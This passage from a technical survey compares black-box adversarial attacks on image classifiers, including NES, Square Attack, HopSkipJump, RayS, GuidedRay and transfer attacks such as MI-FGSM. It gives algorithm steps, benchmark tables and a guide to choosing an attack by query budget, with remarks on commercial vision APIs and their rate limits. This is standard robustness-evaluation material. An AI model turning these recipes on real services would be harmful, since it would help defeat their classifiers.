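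With the 32×32 perturbation alone, ZOO succeeded on 88.9% of 150 ImageNet images, using up to 384,000 queries and about 20 minutes for each. The average ℓ2 distance was 1.20, compared with 0.37 for C&W. A targeted attack to make the model classify a bagel as a "grand piano" took far longer, needing 15,227 iterations, or about 3.9 million queries, before it first succeeded. The same attack failed without the gradual increase in resolution.

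### Measuring random directions

Natural evolution strategies (NES) change all the values at once in a random direction. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, used them to estimate the gradient from m random directions u:

g = 1/(2mσ) · Σ [F(x + σuᵢ) − F(x − σuᵢ)]·uᵢ

F is the probability of the target class, σ is 0.001, and the entries of each u come from a normal distribution. The sum gains a multiple of u if F rises along u and loses one if F falls. The attack then takes a PGD step using the sign of g.

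Suppose F has a slope of 2 for one value and −1 for another. Along the direction (1, 1), F rises at a rate of 1, so this direction contributes (1, 1), which has the wrong sign for the second value. Along (1, −1), F rises at a rate of 3, which contributes (3, −3). Their average is (2, −1), the exact gradient.

The attacker can test far fewer directions than an image has values, so the gradient estimate is poor. With 25 directions and 268,203 values, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is only about 0.01. The estimate still works because the random errors largely cancel over many steps, while the small part along the true gradient adds up.

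With 50 queries per step and ε = 0.05, NES made Inception-v3 assign a randomly chosen wrong class to 99.2% of 1,000 images. It used a median of 11,550 queries. One commercial service at the time charged $2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500, so an attack with that many queries would have cost about $22.

Some services return scores for only the top few classes, which may not include the target class. Ilyas and colleagues therefore start from a photograph of the target class, then alternate between moving it closer to the original image and using NES to raise the target class's score. When the model returned only the top class and its probability, the attack succeeded 93.6% of the time, but the median number of queries rose to 49,624. A similar attack with ε = 0.1 made Google's Cloud Vision service label a photograph of skiers as a dog.

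Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) makes almost the same estimate, but every entry of u is +1 or −1, as in the example above. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, compared SPSA, NES and ZOO on 100 ImageNet images at ε = 2/255. They ran each attack for up to 300 steps against ResNet-50, a common ImageNet network, with 75% accuracy on clean images.

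| Estimates per step | Accuracy left by SPSA | NES | ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 29% | 30% | 72% |
| 2,048 | 2% | 2% | 43% |
| 8,192 | 0% | 0% | 10% |

SPSA and NES perform almost equally in this comparison. It is unfair to ZOO, which ran without reducing its search space or sampling important regions more often.

Uesato and colleagues chose SPSA to test defences, not to save queries. It needs no derivatives, so it works even if part of the defence can't be differentiated. Against a defence that compressed each image as a JPEG before classifying it, adversarial images made for the undefended network reduced accuracy to 15%, and SPSA reduced it to 0%. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, where gradients guide attacks well, accuracy was 51% under SPSA and 47% under PGD. SPSA succeeded where PGD failed on only 0.2% of images.

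### Reusing what is already known about the gradient

*Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) proved that NES is close to the best possible estimate for an attacker who knows nothing about the gradient in advance. Saving queries therefore requires some prior knowledge, and the paper found two regularities that provide it. The gradient changes slowly during an attack, so gradients at consecutive steps have a cosine similarity of about 0.9. Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar gradients, so an attacker can use one estimate for a whole 6×6 tile, which reduces the number of unknowns from 268,203 to about 7,500.

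The resulting attack, Bandits, keeps a running guess v of the gradient and improves it at every step:

1. Draw a random direction u with one value per tile and colour.
2. Form two alternative guesses, v + δu and v − δu, where δ is a small constant.
3. Move the image slightly along each alternative and query the model both times.
4. Shift v towards the alternative that gave the higher loss, by an amount that depends on the difference.
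5. Move the image one step in the direction of v and project it back into the budget.

Bandits uses two queries to update its gradient estimate, while NES used 100 per step in the same ℓ∞ comparison. On Inception-v3, with a limit of 10,000 queries, NES failed on 22.2% of images. Bandits failed on 11.6% when it only reused gradient information from earlier steps, and on 4.6% when it also grouped pixels into tiles.

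FGSM can succeed with only a rough estimate of the gradient. In another test, Ilyas and colleagues gave it the correct sign for a random 20% of the gradient's values and random signs for the rest, so about 60% of all signs were correct. A single step with ε = 0.05 fooled the network on more than 60% of images.

### SimBA: keeping any step that helps

The Simple Black-box Attack (SimBA), from *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), changes an image in small steps without estimating a gradient. It picks a direction from a fixed set and tries a step along it. If the probability of the true class doesn't fall, it tries the opposite step. It keeps a step only if that probability falls, then moves on to another direction, so each direction takes at most two queries.

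Because the directions are perpendicular to each other and have length 1, the perturbation's squared ℓ2 length after T accepted steps of size s is at most T·s². For example, 625 accepted steps of size 0.2 give a length of at most 5.

In the simplest version, each direction changes a single colour value. Another version, SimBA-DCT, uses the wave patterns of the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses. It keeps to low frequencies because smooth noise fools networks more easily. *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* (2022) tried to improve on these waves with directions computed from networks' gradients. The new directions worked much better than single values but no better overall than the waves, so the waves may be about as good as any fixed set of directions.

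SimBA is still in use, and *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) calls it a strong baseline. Its weakness is that its steps are small and later ones can't undo earlier ones.

### Square Attack

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, also keep only the changes that help, but their changes are large and reversible. The ℓ∞ version works like this:

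1. Divide the image into vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, raise or lower each colour by the full ε, choosing at random.
2. Place a square of the current size at a random position.
3. For each colour, choose plus or minus at random. Set every value in the square to its original value plus or minus ε, and clip it to the valid range.
4. Query the model. Keep the change if the margin fell, and otherwise undo it.
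5. Repeat from step 2 until the label changes or the queries run out, shrinking the square on a fixed schedule.

Each attempt takes one query. The first square covers 5% of the image, and the area of new squares halves after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 of the 10,000 iterations. In a 224×224 image, the squares shrink from 50 pixels wide to 3. Early squares make coarse changes, when almost any change may help, and later ones make finer corrections.

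The attack changes every pixel value by +ε or −ε, except where clipping reduces the change, so the perturbation is at a corner of the ℓ∞ box. FGSM's perturbation is also at a corner, and Andriushchenko and colleagues observed that successful ℓ∞ perturbations usually lie at or near one. The attack therefore has to find only the sign of each change.

Squares suit convolutional networks, which slide small square filters across the image. For a given number of changed pixels, a square contains more complete filter positions than any other shape. The paper tested these choices on ResNet-50, where every variant succeeded on all the images:

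| Shape of each change | Signs | Start | Mean queries | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | one per value | stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered pixels | one per colour | stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | one per value | stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Rectangle | one per colour | stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | one per colour | random | 91 | 26 |
| Square | one per colour | stripes | 73 | 11 |

Grouping the pixels helped most, whichever signs the attack used. The striped start mainly helped on easy images, where it cut the median by more than half.

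Under an ℓ2 limit, enlarging the perturbation in one place leaves less budget for the rest. The ℓ2 version therefore picks two square windows, erases the perturbation in one and uses the freed budget in the other.

The main comparison used 1,000 ImageNet images and three networks without adversarial training, with a limit of 10,000 queries per image. SignHunter, another attack in the table, searches for the sign of the gradient in large blocks and then in smaller ones. Each cell gives the failure rate, then the mean and median number of queries over successful attacks.

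| Attack | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ℓ∞, ε = 0.05** | | | |
| Bandits | 3.4%; 957, 218 | 1.4%; 727, 136 | 2.0%; 394, 36 |
| SignHunter | 1.0%; 471, 95 | 0.1%; 129, 39 | 0.3%; 95, 43 |
| Square Attack | 0.3%; 197, 24 | 0.0%; 73, 11 | 0.0%; 31, 1 |
| **ℓ2, ε = 5** | | | |
| Bandits | 9.8%; 1,486, 660 | 6.8%; 939, 392 | 10.2%; 511, 196 |
| SimBA-DCT | 35.5%; 651, 564 | 12.7%; 582, 467 | 7.9%; 452, 360 |
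| Square Attack | 7.1%; 1,100, 385 | 0.7%; 616, 170 | 0.8%; 377, 109 |

Square Attack has the lowest failure rate in every column. Its median of 1 query on VGG-16 means the random stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the images. These conditions were easy, though, because none of the networks had any defence and an ε of 0.05 is almost 13 brightness levels, more than three times RobustBench's ImageNet budget.

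Bandits does better in this table than in its own paper because Andriushchenko and colleagues fixed an error in how its code prepared the images. Before the fix, its failure rate on VGG-16 under ℓ∞ was 8.4%. SimBA has no fixed budget and tries to keep its perturbation small, so they counted it as successful if the perturbation's length stayed below 5.

### Why mean query counts can mislead

In the ℓ2 results for Inception-v3, SimBA used a mean of 651 queries and Square Attack used 1,100. These means cover only successful attacks, and SimBA failed on five times as many images. Its mean may be lower partly because it excludes more of the hard images, which take many queries.

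Suppose two attacks each try four images with a limit of 10,000 queries:

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 100 | 200 |
| Image 2 | 200 | 400 |
| Image 3 | 300 | 600 |
| Image 4 | 5,000 | fails |
| Mean over successes | 1,400 | 400 |
| Mean over images both solve | 200 | 400 |
| Median, with the failure ranked last | 250 | 500 |

Attack A is twice as fast as attack B on the three images that B solves, and it also solves the fourth. The usual mean covers only the images each attack solves, so including the fourth image in A's mean makes A look three and a half times as slow as B.

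The order reverses on the images that Square Attack, SimBA and Bandits all succeeded on, where Square Attack averaged 352 queries and SimBA 647. The order also reverses in *Prior Convictions*. Bandits without tiles averaged 1,781 queries and NES 1,735, but Bandits averaged only 1,214 on the images that NES succeeded on.

Comparing attacks only on images where all of them succeeded also leaves out every image on which the weakest attack failed. A median query count that ranks failures last uses all the images, as long as the attack succeeds on more than half. A curve of success rate against number of queries is better still, because readers can compare the attacks at whatever query limit applies to their case.

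### Square Attack on defended models

Gradient masking can also defeat finite-difference attacks, because they measure the slope near one point. Square Attack instead compares the margins of two clearly different images. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested it on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, against which many gradient attacks perform poorly, with perturbations limited to an ℓ2 norm of 2. With 10,000 queries, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 16.7%, about the same as FAB from a single start, while Bandits reduced it only to 80.1% and SimBA to 87.6%.

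On the same network under ℓ∞, at ε = 0.3, Square Attack left 88.25% accuracy, almost matching the best white-box result of 88.13%. It used 50 runs of up to 20,000 queries each, or up to a million queries per image, so the small counts in the ImageNet table are of little use for estimating how many queries it takes to test a robust model. AutoAttack includes Square Attack as a check on its gradient-based attacks.

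### When a surrogate saves queries

An attacker who has a similar model, called a surrogate, can use its gradient as a first guess at the target's gradient, then correct that guess with queries. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) compared score-based attacks and found that the two best, MCG and PRGF, both use surrogates in this way. They also stayed effective with small perturbation budgets. Square Attack was the best of the random-search methods. The comparison covers attacks published from 2017 to 2023, so it doesn't settle which attack is best now.

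How much a surrogate helps depends on how closely it resembles the target. *Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* reports very effective attacks when the two are convolutional networks trained for the same task. Zheng and colleagues found that adversarial images transfer better between models trained the same way, so a normally trained surrogate will probably help less against an adversarially trained target.

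Query counts also leave out the work of obtaining the surrogate. Training one for ImageNet takes a lot of computation, so it makes little sense to do so for a few images if Square Attack can fool the target in a few hundred queries. Using a surrogate makes more sense if the attacker already has a suitable model, plans to attack many images, or faces a strict limit on queries.

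## Attacking with only the predicted label

Score-based attacks work because even a tiny change to an image moves the class scores a little. If a service returns only the label, the attacker can't see those movements. For an image with a margin of 5, changes that bring the margin to 4.9 and to 5.1 both give the same label, so the attacker can't tell which one helped. The label shows the effect of a tiny change only at the decision boundary, where the margin is zero and a change in one direction gives the wrong label while the opposite change gives the right one.

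An attacker can find a point on the decision boundary by starting from any misclassified image, however different from the original. The attacker queries the midpoint between the two images, keeps the half whose ends have different labels, and repeats. This binary search takes ten queries to locate a boundary point to within a thousandth of the starting distance. That point is usually far from the original. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, note that searching along a random direction gives perturbations orders of magnitude larger than those of typical gradient attacks. Most decision-based attacks therefore start with a large perturbation and shorten it, which makes them minimum-norm attacks. A tester with a fixed ε can stop once the perturbation is no larger than ε.

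### Walking along the boundary

Brendel and colleagues' Boundary Attack starts from random noise that the model misclassifies or, for a targeted attack, from any image that the model assigns to the target class. It then repeats these steps:

1. Take a small random step sideways, keeping the distance to the original the same.
2. Query the model. If the label is correct again, discard the step.
3. Otherwise, move slightly towards the original and query again. Keep the new image if it is still misclassified.
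4. Adjust both step sizes. Near a flat boundary, about half of the sideways steps should stay on the misclassified side, so if far fewer do, the steps are too long.

The attack has converged when the step towards the original image shrinks to nearly zero. On 250 ImageNet images and a ResNet-50, its median ℓ2 perturbation was about 15% larger than DeepFool's and a third smaller than C&W's, although both use gradients. Because the attack needs no gradient, it also defeated defensive distillation.

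Its weakness is the number of queries. Many random steps fail, and the attack learns nothing from a failed step except to try another.

### HopSkipJump: estimating which way the boundary faces

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use the failed steps as well. Their attack sends out random probes from a point on the boundary and uses all the answers to estimate the normal, the direction that leads most directly into the misclassified region:

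normal ≈ 1/(B − 1) · Σ (φᵢ − φ̄)·uᵢ

Each of the B probes adds a tiny step in a random direction uᵢ to the boundary point. φᵢ is +1 if the model misclassifies the result and −1 if it doesn't, and φ̄ is the average of the φᵢ. Subtracting φ̄ from each φᵢ helps when the point is not exactly on the boundary. If 90 of 100 probes are misclassified, φ̄ is 0.8, so each of those 90 gets a weight of 0.2, while each of the ten correctly classified probes, which are more informative, gets −1.8.

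Labels give a rougher estimate of the best direction than scores do. Suppose that direction is (2, −1). The probes (1, 1) and (1, −1) both lead to a misclassification, and their opposites don't. An attacker with scores could see that the second probe helps three times as much as the first, but an attacker with only labels weights them equally, so the estimate points along (1, 0). Using many probes from all directions corrects this error on average.

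One iteration of HopSkipJump works like this:

1. Find the boundary by binary search between the current misclassified image and the original.
2. Estimate the normal with 100 probes, or more in later iterations.
3. Step along the normal into the misclassified region. In iteration t, the first step length to try is the current distance to the original divided by √t. Halve it until the result is misclassified.

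The next binary search brings the image back to the boundary at a point closer to the original. Suppose the original is at (0, 0), the model misclassifies every image whose second value is above 1, and the attack has reached the boundary at (2, 1), a distance of 2.24. The normal to the boundary is (0, 1), so the first step moves the image to (2, 3.24). Searching back towards the original reaches the boundary at (0.62, 1), a distance of 1.18. The next iteration reduces the distance to 1.06, close to the minimum of 1.

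On ImageNet, the binary search takes about 26 queries under ℓ2 with the paper's settings, so 1,000 queries allow about five iterations. Chen and colleagues used 100 ImageNet images and a ResNet-50 to compare the attack with Boundary Attack and OPT, which is described below. The table gives the median ℓ2 distance after a given number of queries.

| Attack | Any wrong class: 1,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 | Random target class: 1,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
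|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| OPT | 33.60 | 13.91 | 5.26 | 84.38 | 71.83 | 53.78 |
| HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

HopSkipJump's adversarial images were closer to the originals after 5,000 queries than Boundary Attack's were after 20,000. Its final untargeted distance of 0.84 is equivalent to changing each pixel value by about half a brightness level. An ℓ∞ version, which steps along the sign of the gradient estimate, reached a median distance of 0.057 (about 15 brightness levels) after 1,000 queries and 0.007 (about 2 levels) after 20,000.

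### Searching over directions

OPT searches for the direction in which the decision boundary is closest to the original image. The distance to the boundary varies gradually with direction, even though the label changes abruptly. OPT can therefore estimate the slope of this distance by finite differences, as score-based attacks do with scores, but measuring each distance takes a whole binary search.

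Sign-OPT avoids most of these searches by checking only whether the boundary is closer along a slightly different direction. It makes one query along the new direction, at the distance where the boundary lay along the old one. If the model misclassifies that point, the new boundary is closer. *ADBA* (2024) extends this idea by comparing two directions at the same distance and keeping the one that causes an error, so it doesn't need the exact boundary for either. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) adds guidance from a surrogate model.

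Chen and Gu (2020), in *RayS*, dropped slope estimates altogether. Like Square Attack, RayS assumes that a good ℓ∞ perturbation changes every value by the same amount, so it searches only for the signs:

1. Start with the direction that raises every value.
2. Flip the signs of one block of values. The first block is the whole image, followed by halves, quarters and ever smaller blocks.
3. Query the point at the best distance so far along the new direction. If the label is correct, reject the direction after this one query.
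4. Otherwise, find the new, shorter distance by binary search and keep the direction.

RayS has no step size to tune. Chen and Gu tested it on 1,000 images from each dataset with up to 10,000 queries. Each cell shows the success rate, followed by the median number of queries for successful attacks.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.031 | ImageNet (ResNet-50), ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | 31.0%; 1,531 | 14.2%; 656 |
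| Sign-OPT | 60.1%; 1,649 | 36.0%; 2,434 |
| HopSkipJump | 99.7%; 714 | 19.9%; 183 |
| RayS | 99.8%; 344 | 99.8%; 296 |

HopSkipJump's low median query count on ImageNet covers only the easiest fifth of the images. Its success rate there is hard to reconcile with its own paper, which reports a median distance of 0.017 after 5,000 queries and therefore success on more than half of the images at ε = 0.05. The images differed, and Chen and colleagues took theirs from only ten classes, but that may not explain such a large gap. RayS is probably the better ℓ∞ attack, though by an uncertain margin on ImageNet. Square Attack, which uses the scores, needed a median of 11 queries at the same ε on a ResNet-50, so losing access to them multiplied the number of queries by roughly 27.

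RayS also exposed weaknesses in three published CIFAR-10 defences. Chen and Gu ran it with a limit of 40,000 queries per image, but its results hardly changed after about 10,000. The table shows accuracy at ε = 0.031.

| Training method | No attack | PGD, 100 steps | Square Attack | RayS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 87.4% | 50.6% | 52.7% | 54.0% |
| Sensible Adversarial Training | 91.9% | 60.1% | 58.2% | 42.5% |
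| Feature Scattering | 91.3% | 70.4% | 55.3% | 44.5% |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 91.0% | 75.3% | 69.0% | 46.9% |

All three defences seem more robust than standard adversarial training when attacked with PGD, but less robust when attacked with RayS. Chen and Gu attribute this to PGD and Square Attack following a loss, which can be a poor guide to how close an image is to being misclassified, while RayS compares distances to the decision boundary directly. On the standard model, where the loss is a good guide, RayS was slightly weaker than PGD and Square Attack.

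### Using the shape of the boundary

HopSkipJump steps away from the boundary and then returns to it in a straight line. The Curvature-aware Geometric Black-box Attack, from *CGBA* (2023), uses the same kind of normal estimate but searches along a semicircle between the boundary point and the original. One end is misclassified and the other is correctly classified, so the semicircle must cross the boundary between them. No point on it is further from the original than the current boundary point, so the search can't increase the distance.

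In the example above, the semicircle from (2, 1) to (0, 0) crosses the boundary at its closest point, (0, 1), which HopSkipJump only approached. It reaches the closest point because the boundary is flat and the normal is exact. For targeted attacks, where the misclassified region is often narrow, the variant CGBA-H repeatedly halves the angle of its turn towards the normal until it finds an image in the target class, then searches along a straight line back to the boundary.

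*TtBA* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Two-third Bridge Attack, which also turns from the current direction towards the normal. If the boundary is curved, turning a little shortens the distance to it, but turning too far lengthens it again. The attack uses binary search to find the turn at which the distance is back to its starting value, then gives the normal two thirds of the weight it has at that turn. Wang and colleagues found this fraction nearly optimal in practice, and the attack beat earlier ones on most of the datasets and models they tried.

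SurFree doesn't estimate a normal. It spends its queries on trying many different directions and uses the boundary's geometry to guide the search.

Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, moved CGBA's search from pixels to a compressed form of the image. Their attack, LGC, uses an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an image into a shorter list of numbers and reconstruct the image from that list. LGC searches for changes to the list, but it doesn't submit the reconstructions directly because they are blurry. Instead, it reconstructs both the altered and the unaltered list and adds the difference between the two reconstructions to the original image.

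They tested the attacks on 200 images or image pairs per ImageNet model, including a vision transformer (ViT). The table gives median ℓ2 distances.

| Attack | ResNet-50, any wrong class: 1,000 queries | 10,000 | ViT, any wrong class: 1,000 | 10,000 | ResNet-50, targeted: 10,000 | ViT, targeted: 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 34.9 | 3.1 | 40.5 | 3.4 | 41.1 | 23.6 |
| HopSkipJump | 23.9 | 3.4 | 24.3 | 3.7 | 18.2 | 9.4 |
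| CGBA | 19.9 | 5.3 | 10.1 | 1.4 | 74.1 | 8.3 |
| CGBA-H | 20.8 | 5.8 | 9.9 | 1.5 | 50.9 | 8.5 |
| LGC | 4.5 | 1.8 | 8.9 | 2.9 | 11.2 | 5.6 |

LGC works best when queries are limited. On the ViT, CGBA had overtaken it by 10,000 queries, perhaps because the autoencoder limits which perturbations LGC can produce. Khine and colleagues argue that LGC's perturbations are also harder to see. On the ViT, LGC scored slightly higher than CGBA on structural similarity, a measure of how alike two images look (0.996 against 0.993).

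The targeted results need more caution. The paper claims that LGC reduces perturbation size sixfold on ResNet-50, but this compares its average distance with that of CGBA, which is designed for untargeted attacks. Compared with HopSkipJump, the reduction is about 1.7-fold. LGC may also have started with an unfair advantage. If its first image is not in the target class, it adjusts the image with up to 50 gradient steps on a cross-entropy loss, but an attacker who sees only labels cannot get such a gradient from the target model.

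### Why a chosen target costs more

An untargeted attack can cross into the nearest wrong class, but a targeted one must reach a particular class that may be much farther away. In Chen and colleagues' ImageNet test, HopSkipJump's targeted distance from the original image was still larger after 20,000 queries than its untargeted distance after 1,000.

Attacks that search over signs have difficulty even finding a direction that reaches the target class. In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured how often directions taken from other images reach it. They subtracted the original from another image, kept only the signs of the differences, and checked 200 distances along that direction. On ImageNet, directions from images of the target class reached that class 10.1% of the time, compared with 0.5% for directions from images of other classes. On CIFAR-10, the rates were 38.7% and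 21.5%. Even an image of the target class often gives a useless direction, because the signs don't record how much each value has to change.

Trying many directions helps if they are different enough. On CIFAR-10, at least one direction worked in 73% of sets of 200 very similar directions, compared with 98% of sets of very different ones, although individual directions worked about equally often in both kinds of set.

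GuidedRay takes an image of the target class and makes varied versions of it by adding noise, rotating it, cropping it or changing its colours. It turns each version into a direction and tests it with one query. When a query returns the target class, GuidedRay finds the boundary along that direction and improves the direction with RayS's block flips.

Yuan and colleagues compared it with five other attacks, including Tangent and Bounce, which both use the boundary's geometry. They gave every attack except RayS one image of the target class. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 images on which each attack succeeded within the given number of queries.

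| Attack | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.03: 500 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 | ImageNet, ε = 0.2: 500 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 0.1 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.7 | 6.1 |
| HopSkipJump | 3.5 | 8.7 | 31.8 | 51.8 | 15.0 | 18.3 | 25.5 | 35.5 |
| Tangent | 1.6 | 9.1 | 31.8 | 51.0 | 14.7 | 16.7 | 27.1 | 33.3 |
| Bounce | 3.7 | 10.8 | 41.5 | 69.5 | 12.8 | 15.6 | 22.7 | 29.0 |
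| RayS | 5.2 | 14.1 | 32.3 | 38.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GuidedRay | 14.4 | 31.3 | 69.5 | 81.0 | 17.1 | 24.6 | 35.6 | 40.2 |

GuidedRay leads in every comparison, but it still failed on most ImageNet images at ε = 0.2. That limit lets each value change by up to 51 brightness levels, which is easy to see. Increasing the number of target-class images to 30 raised its success on ImageNet within 5,000 queries to 77.4%. Against adversarial training, GuidedRay succeeded on only 5.7% of CIFAR-10 images, and no other attack tested exceeded 1.3%.

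In untargeted attacks, GuidedRay has little advantage over RayS. On ImageNet at ε = 0.03, GuidedRay succeeded on 93.9% of images within 5,000 queries, RayS on 93.4%, and HopSkipJump on 19.2%.

*Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) also improves the start of a targeted attack. Its method uses the edges in the target image to decide how to move that image closer to the original without losing the target label. The paper reports that this takes nearly 70% fewer queries than earlier methods when queries are limited.

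### Very small query budgets

With only a hundred queries, HopSkipJump can barely estimate one normal to the decision boundary. The Bayes attack from *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Shukla, Sahu and colleagues, 2021) instead tests complete perturbations within a fixed ε and stops at the first success. It chooses each perturbation by Bayesian optimisation, which uses past results to predict how promising untested points are and how uncertain each prediction is. All failures look the same, so the results mainly show which areas to avoid.

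Bayesian optimisation works poorly with many unknowns, so the attack searches over at most 972 numbers for a colour image. Under an ℓ∞ limit, these numbers form a coarse 18×18 perturbation that the attack enlarges to fit the image. Under an ℓ2 limit, they set the strengths of the low-frequency waves that make up the perturbation.

Shukla and colleagues tested attacks on a ResNet-50 with ImageNet images, allowing up to 1,000 queries and an ℓ∞ perturbation limit of 0.05. The Bayes attack fooled the model on 67.5% of images, averaging 46 queries per success, while Sign-OPT succeeded on 10.3%. Their comparison did not include RayS. In Chen and Gu's test with the same perturbation limit, RayS fooled a ResNet-50 on about half of the images within 300 queries and eventually on nearly all of them, so it probably overtakes the Bayes attack well before 1,000 queries.

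Under ℓ2, smooth perturbations account for much of the Bayes attack's gain over Sign-OPT. With a perturbation budget of 20, Sign-OPT succeeded on 43.5% of images, Sign-OPT restricted to smooth waves on 56.0%, and the Bayes attack on 66.7%. With a budget of 5, the Bayes attack succeeded on only 20.1%.

### Choosing by norm, target and query limit

| Norm | Goal | Queries per image | Reasonable choice |
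|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | any wrong class | up to about 100 | Bayes attack |
| ℓ∞ | any wrong class | several hundred or more | RayS |
| ℓ∞ | chosen class | 500 or more | GuidedRay, with several images of the target class |
| ℓ2 | any wrong class | up to about 100 | Bayes attack |
| ℓ2 | any wrong class | about 1,000 | LGC, if a suitable autoencoder is available |
| ℓ2 | any wrong class | 10,000 or more | CGBA and HopSkipJump, keeping the smaller perturbation |
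| ℓ2 | chosen class | 10,000 or more | HopSkipJump and CGBA-H, keeping the smaller perturbation |

The choice of attack is less certain for ℓ2 than for ℓ∞. HopSkipJump's median untargeted distance on a ResNet-50 after 1,000 queries was 9.75 in its own paper but 23.9 in Khine and colleagues' tests, a larger gap than separates many rival attacks. Khine and colleagues also found that CGBA did much better than HopSkipJump on the ViT but worse on ResNet-50 after 10,000 queries, so it makes sense to try both on a few images first.

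A service's limits may matter more than the choice of attack. When Chen and colleagues wrote, Google's image service accepted 1,800 requests per minute, so 20,000 queries would have taken at least 11 minutes per image. They also point out that a service may flag a burst of similar images as fraud. For targeted attacks, splitting the queries between two starting images is better than using them all on one, because HopSkipJump can get stuck at a poor solution if it starts from an unsuitable image of the target class.

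## Attacking a model without querying it

An attacker who cannot query the target can compute an adversarial image on a surrogate model and submit it to the target once. The image often transfers, meaning it fools the target too, because models trained for the same task share some weaknesses. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that transfer is more likely when the two models' loss gradients point in similar directions. The attacker gets no feedback from the target, so the choice of surrogate can matter as much as the choice of attack.

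### Why a stronger attack can transfer worse

*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared more than a hundred attacks in a benchmark called TransferAttack. It used 1,000 ImageNet-style images and, for most attacks, a ResNet-50 as the surrogate, with ε = 16/255 and ten steps. The targets were three other convolutional networks, four vision transformers (which process an image as a sequence of patches) and five defences.

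FGSM fooled the surrogate on 49.2% of images, and I-FGSM, its repeated version, fooled it on 99.6%. On the other 12 models and defences, the order reversed. FGSM averaged 28.7% and I-FGSM only 21.7%. (These averages leave out the surrogate, which the paper's printed averages include.)

The usual explanation is that I-FGSM overfits the surrogate, much as a model can overfit its training data. Each further step adapts the perturbation to details of the surrogate's loss that other models may not share. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Augmentation in Hypothesis Space* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares making an adversarial image that works on models it was not made for to training a model that works on images it has never seen.

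The benchmark counts every wrong label as a success, including any mistakes a model would make without an attack. The adversarially trained target had an error rate of 39.7% to 40.6% under FGSM, I-FGSM and several other weak attacks, so the attacks probably didn't cause most of those errors.

### Using more than the current gradient

The momentum iterative method (MI-FGSM), from *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), reduces overfitting by carrying gradients over from earlier steps:

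g ← μ·g + ∇L(x', y) / ‖∇L(x', y)‖₁

x' ← clip(x' + α·sign(g))

The running total g starts at zero, and μ controls how quickly old gradients fade. With the usual μ = 1 they don't fade at all. Dividing by the ℓ1 norm gives each step's gradient the same total size, so a step with a large gradient can't dominate the total.

Suppose that in three steps the scaled gradients for two input values are (0.8, 0.2), (0.9, −0.1) and (0.7, −0.3). I-FGSM raises the second value once and then lowers it twice. MI-FGSM's running totals are (0.8, 0.2), (1.7, 0.1) and (2.4, −0.2), so it raises the second value twice and lowers it only in the third step.

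In the benchmark, momentum raised the average success rate on the 12 other models and defences from 21.7% to 33.1% without extra passes. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reports that MI-FGSM's success rate levels off as the number of steps grows, while I-FGSM's falls.

Variance tuning also uses gradients from points around the current image. At each step, VMI-FGSM, the version with momentum, averages the gradients at random nearby points, subtracts the gradient at the image itself, and adds the difference to the next step's gradient. If one value has a gradient of 0.5 at the image but an average of 0.1 at the nearby points, the correction is −0.4, because the large gradient is probably specific to that image. VMI-FGSM averaged 48.8% on the 12 targets. With the usual 20 nearby points, however, it computes 21 gradients per step, or 420 passes in ten steps compared with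 20 for MI-FGSM.

### The NIPS 2017 competition

The first large comparison of transfer attacks was a competition that Google Brain organised at NIPS 2017, a machine-learning conference, to encourage new attacks and defences. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues describe it in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018). It attracted 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defence teams, according to *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017).

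The organisers used 5,000 images that the teams had not seen, and set ε between 4 and 16 brightness levels. Each attack produced one altered image per original, and the organisers ran every altered image through every defence. An attack therefore could not adapt to a particular defence and had to transfer to many models at once.

MI-FGSM won both the untargeted and the targeted contest. The untargeted entry took ten steps and attacked eight models together by averaging their logits, giving one model less weight. Its win is evidence for combining momentum with a large ensemble, not for momentum alone.

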